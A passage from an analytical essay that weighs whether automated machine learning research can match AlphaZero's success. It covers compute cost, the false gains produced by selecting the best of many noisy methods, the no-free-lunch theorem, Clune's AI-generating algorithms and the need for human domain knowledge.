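The comparison is rough because the processors were of different kinds, but that can't explain such large differences. At $3 per processor-hour, 44 million half-hour training runs would cost $66 million, which a large AI company could afford. The same number of runs of the OpenRSI model would cost more than $380 billion.

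AlphaZero also got more from each trial than an ordinary AutoML search does. Each game had roughly 90 positions, and every one became a training example. The search gets only a single score from a whole training run. A research agent can get more from a run by reading its error messages and training logs.

The obvious reply is that computing will get cheaper. Sutton said in an interview published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (Jin Yezi, 2026) that computing power had doubled every 18 months for decades. If the price of computing halves that often, a training run that costs $8,700 today will cost about $8.50 in fifteen years.

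Training runs, unlike chess games, get bigger as computing gets cheaper, because researchers use the extra computing to train larger models. Lindauer and colleagues note that people who have to train the largest model their hardware allows cannot do many runs, and this will be just as true when the hardware is a thousand times better.

They place more hope in running thousands of short experiments on small models and using statistics to predict the results on larger ones. This often works, as it did for Karpathy's agent, but Lion's advantage faded as language models grew. A search can also cost less if it makes better proposals. AlphaEvolve needed far fewer proposals than an earlier system because its language models had already learned so much from people, so it saved computing by receiving more human guidance.

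Machine learning does have one advantage over most sciences. Sutton told Patel that a program can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of a physical action by observing them. A training run is itself a computation, so nobody has to grow cells or build a robot to find out whether a new optimiser works. Trials in machine learning therefore differ from trials in chess in how much computation they take, though the difference is very large for the biggest models.

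### The best of 150 useless methods

A search that tries many methods and keeps the best usually reports an improvement, even if none of them works. A short calculation gives the size of this false improvement.

Suppose that a search tries n methods and none has any effect. Each measured gain is then only random error. Assume that the errors are independent and follow the standard bell curve, measured in standard errors (the typical size of an error). The chance that one method scores below z is Φ(z), the cumulative probability of that curve. The chance that all n score below z is Φ(z) multiplied by itself n times, or Φ(z)ⁿ. The best score is equally likely to be above or below z when

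Φ(z)ⁿ = 1/2.

Each team of Anthropic's agents scored about 150 methods in August. For n = 150, Φ(z) has to be 0.9954, so z is about 2.6.

| Useless methods tried | Typical best score, in standard errors above zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 150 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 |

If the standard error is one percentage point of accuracy, the best of 150 useless methods will appear to add 2.6 points. If someone had tested only that method, the result would look convincing, because a gain that large happens by luck only about once in 200 tries. With 150 methods, there is a 98% chance that at least one will pass the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors.

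Luck can also hide a real improvement. If one of the 150 methods truly adds one standard error and the other 149 add nothing, the good method will come first only about 6% of the time. If it adds four standard errors, it will come first nearly 90% of the time. Noise is therefore a much bigger problem for a search that makes many small improvements than for one that finds a large improvement.

The usual remedy is to test the winner again on new data, where a useless method will score zero on average. Retesting the best ten is better, since a good method may have come fifth. In chess, retesting takes very little compute. A match of 10,000 games without draws measures a win rate to within about half a percentage point, and would take about ten processor-hours at AlphaZero's training speed.

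Retraining a machine learning model and testing it on the same cases does not remove the error that comes from the choice of cases. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 test cases right, its score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, because a different 1,000 cases would have given a slightly different result. A chess program can always play new games to reduce this kind of error, but a hospital with records of 1,000 patients cannot generate more patients. Competing models tend to fail on the same cases, so chance usually makes their scores differ by less than the standard error suggests, but the highest score still tends to overstate that model's accuracy.

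Selection also makes it harder for people to learn from a search. Lindauer and colleagues warn that the search's records are biased because the program runs most of its trials on designs that seem promising. Suppose it tries a high learning rate only with large networks, and large networks do well on the task. Someone reading the records could easily attribute the good results to the learning rate when they came from the size of the network.

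### One game and many tasks

Silver and colleagues used the same AlphaZero method for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate copy from scratch for each game, so what each copy learned was specific to its game. They considered chess and shogi less suited to the network than Go, where the same rules apply all over the board. In chess, for example, pawns move only forwards and have an extra option on their first move. AlphaZero still beat a leading program at each of the three games, so a single learning method can cope with some variety.

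The variety in machine learning is much greater, and nobody can guarantee in advance that two tasks have anything in common. A famous result, the no-free-lunch theorem, seems to make this a fatal problem. David Wolpert and William Macready, who published it in 1997, considered a finite set of designs and a finite set of possible scores. For any two search strategies a and b that never try the same design twice,

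Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b).

Here f assigns a score to every design, and each sum runs over all possible f. The number of designs tried so far is m, and d is any list of m scores. If every f is equally likely, the theorem implies that all strategies have the same chance of producing any given list of scores. On average, therefore, no strategy finds good designs sooner than random search.

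If three designs can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible ways to assign the scores. A strategy that tries two designs will find a 1 in six of the eight cases, whichever design it tries first and however it uses the first score to choose the second.

Wolpert had proved a similar result about learning. If there are two possible labels and every way of labelling the unseen examples is equally likely, every learning method labels half of those examples correctly on average.

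The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on real tasks because it averages over all possible tasks with equal weight, and almost all of these have no pattern. A table with 20 yes-or-no columns, for example, has 1,048,576 possible rows, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 ways to give each row a yes-or-no answer. Programs shorter than a million bits can describe fewer than one in 2 to the power of 48,000 of these. Nearly all possible tasks therefore have no rule much shorter than a complete list of the answers. People collect data because they expect a simpler pattern, such as similar customers behaving in similar ways.

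The theorem also cannot explain why people would be better than programs, since a researcher choosing which design to try next is following a search strategy too. If the theorem ruled out automated design, it would also rule out human design.

A system needs assumptions that suit its tasks. In AutoML, people have supplied most of these by designing the search space or, for TabPFN, the generator of artificial tables. A system can also learn assumptions from earlier tasks, but they will help only if later tasks are similar. DiscoRL's learning rule worked in games very different from the ones used to discover it. Architecture searches were less successful, and mostly did worse on new image datasets than on the one their developers had used for tuning. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much learning from one task helps with another, and the answer may differ between learning rules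 and architectures.

### Playing a game and designing the player

AlphaZero became better at chess than any human player, but people chose its network, tree search and loss function. Its victories do not show that a program could have made those choices, and AutoML has to compete with human designers at making them. Taken literally, the chess precedent covers only systems that find good solutions using a learning method people gave them.

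*The Bitter Lesson* does not clearly imply that machines will invent their own learning methods. Sutton wants researchers to stop building in what they know about the world and to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such knowledge, but someone still has to invent those meta-methods. In the interview with Patel, he said that people may design AIs that then design other AIs, but he was describing a stage in the history of the universe and gave no date.

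A better reply is that design is also a kind of game. The moves are changes to a program, and the score is how well the program learns. AutoML-Zero, DiscoRL and the search that produced Lion all worked this way, and each found something that beat at least some human designs. People designed those searches too, so a sceptic can raise the same objection one level up, about the searches. But the objection matters only if every level needs as much human insight as the one below it. AutoML-Zero's evolutionary cycle needed very little, but people used much more judgement in choosing its operations and tasks.

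*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) turned this idea into a research programme. It contrasts the "manual AI approach" with an AI-generating algorithm, which would itself learn how to produce general AI. Programs would have to design the architectures, design the learning algorithms and create the environments in which the systems learn, all of which people now mostly do. Creating the environments would also partly solve the problem of variety, since the system would generate its own tasks.

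Clune's example is Darwinian evolution, a simple process that produced human intelligence. Evolution is a stronger precedent than chess in one way, because it produced the designers themselves. But it took billions of years, so it does not show that a similar search is practical. DiscoRL is good evidence that programs can discover learning algorithms. There is less evidence that they can create the environments, and a small experiment that replaced human-designed games with random ones produced a worse learning rule.

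In 2019, Clune thought that either approach could be the first to reach general AI. According to The Next Web (2026), he is one of eight co-founders of Recursive, which wants to build AI that improves AI and then apply the method to other sciences. In a launch statement quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company says that recursively self-improving AI will be the fastest path to superintelligence. This prediction is bolder than Clune's in 2019, but it comes from the company and not from a paper by Clune.

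In July, Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, said that the company's automated research system had already outperformed "years of human optimization". He said this in Amazon's (2026) announcement of a $410 million computing agreement with Recursive. Even if he is right, the system may have done this without inventing a new approach. Karpathy's agent, for example, mostly adjusted constants.

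Lindauer and colleagues, citing Clune's paper, accept that AutoML could in principle outcompete human researchers. But in 2024 they thought it was unlikely to produce a breakthrough on the level of the transformer soon without human experts closely involved. They expected it to speed up research by running large numbers of experiments that each need little compute, and listed Swish and Lion among the early examples.

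They do not appear to have published a newer forecast. The public evidence still fits the old one, since people designed Muon, and METR found that AI at Anthropic still depended on people for the most important advances in training. But breakthroughs like the transformer are rare even when people do the research, so two years without an automated one is weak evidence. The forecast will be hard to refute, because a company's experts are likely to be closely involved in any project that expensive.

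### Knowing what the problem is

A chess program starts with a fully defined problem, but an applied machine learning project often starts with a vague question and untidy data. Ecologists studying how warming affects shrubs in the tundra, for example, had to combine plant measurements with separate temperature records. They matched the two by place and date, standardised misspelled plant names and removed implausible measurements. A program can do each of these steps, but only after someone has realised that the temperature records are relevant.

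Experts also use their knowledge after modelling has started. Lindauer and colleagues describe projects in which an early result leads a data scientist to collect new data, which changes the choice of model. An expert may also notice that a model is doing suspiciously well and find that the answers have leaked into its inputs. Lindauer and colleagues, like De Bie and colleagues, therefore want automated systems to support experts instead of replacing them.

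Language models have weakened this objection since Khuat and colleagues wrote about it. These models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, which gives them a basis for turning a date into a day of the week. Amazon's agent even detected that the engineers' system ignored most of the books. But a model still can't take into account that an office is in a wealthy area unless that fact is in its data or a person supplies it, perhaps in response to the model's query.

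Such knowledge is not always insight into machine learning. A doctor who tells a system that the laboratory changed its equipment in March supplies a vital fact but no insight into how to learn. People could keep supplying such facts indefinitely and still get more insight into learning methods from AutoML than they give it. Deciding what to predict is harder to classify, because it often takes knowledge of both the application and machine learning.

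Sutton would like agents to take over part of this work as well. In a talk in July, he proposed that an agent should define its own subproblems (Hu Hanyan 2026, for the Chinese news site The Paper). It would learn a skill for bringing about each feature of its situation that matters. In the interview with Jin and other reporters, he compared this to a baby that plays with a toy until it stops learning anything and then turns to something else. An agent that could measure its own progress might use that progress as an internal reward in the same way. Sutton admits that nobody can build the full system yet, and that general AI may be five, ten or even twenty years away. In his scheme, the main reward would still come from outside the agent.

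He also explains why success at chess may not carry over to ordinary applications. According to Sequoia Capital, he and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the new lab, believe that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. AlphaZero could learn everything from simulated games because its simulation of chess was exact. A company predicting what its customers will buy has no exact simulation of them, and when their habits change, it has to wait for new data to find out how.
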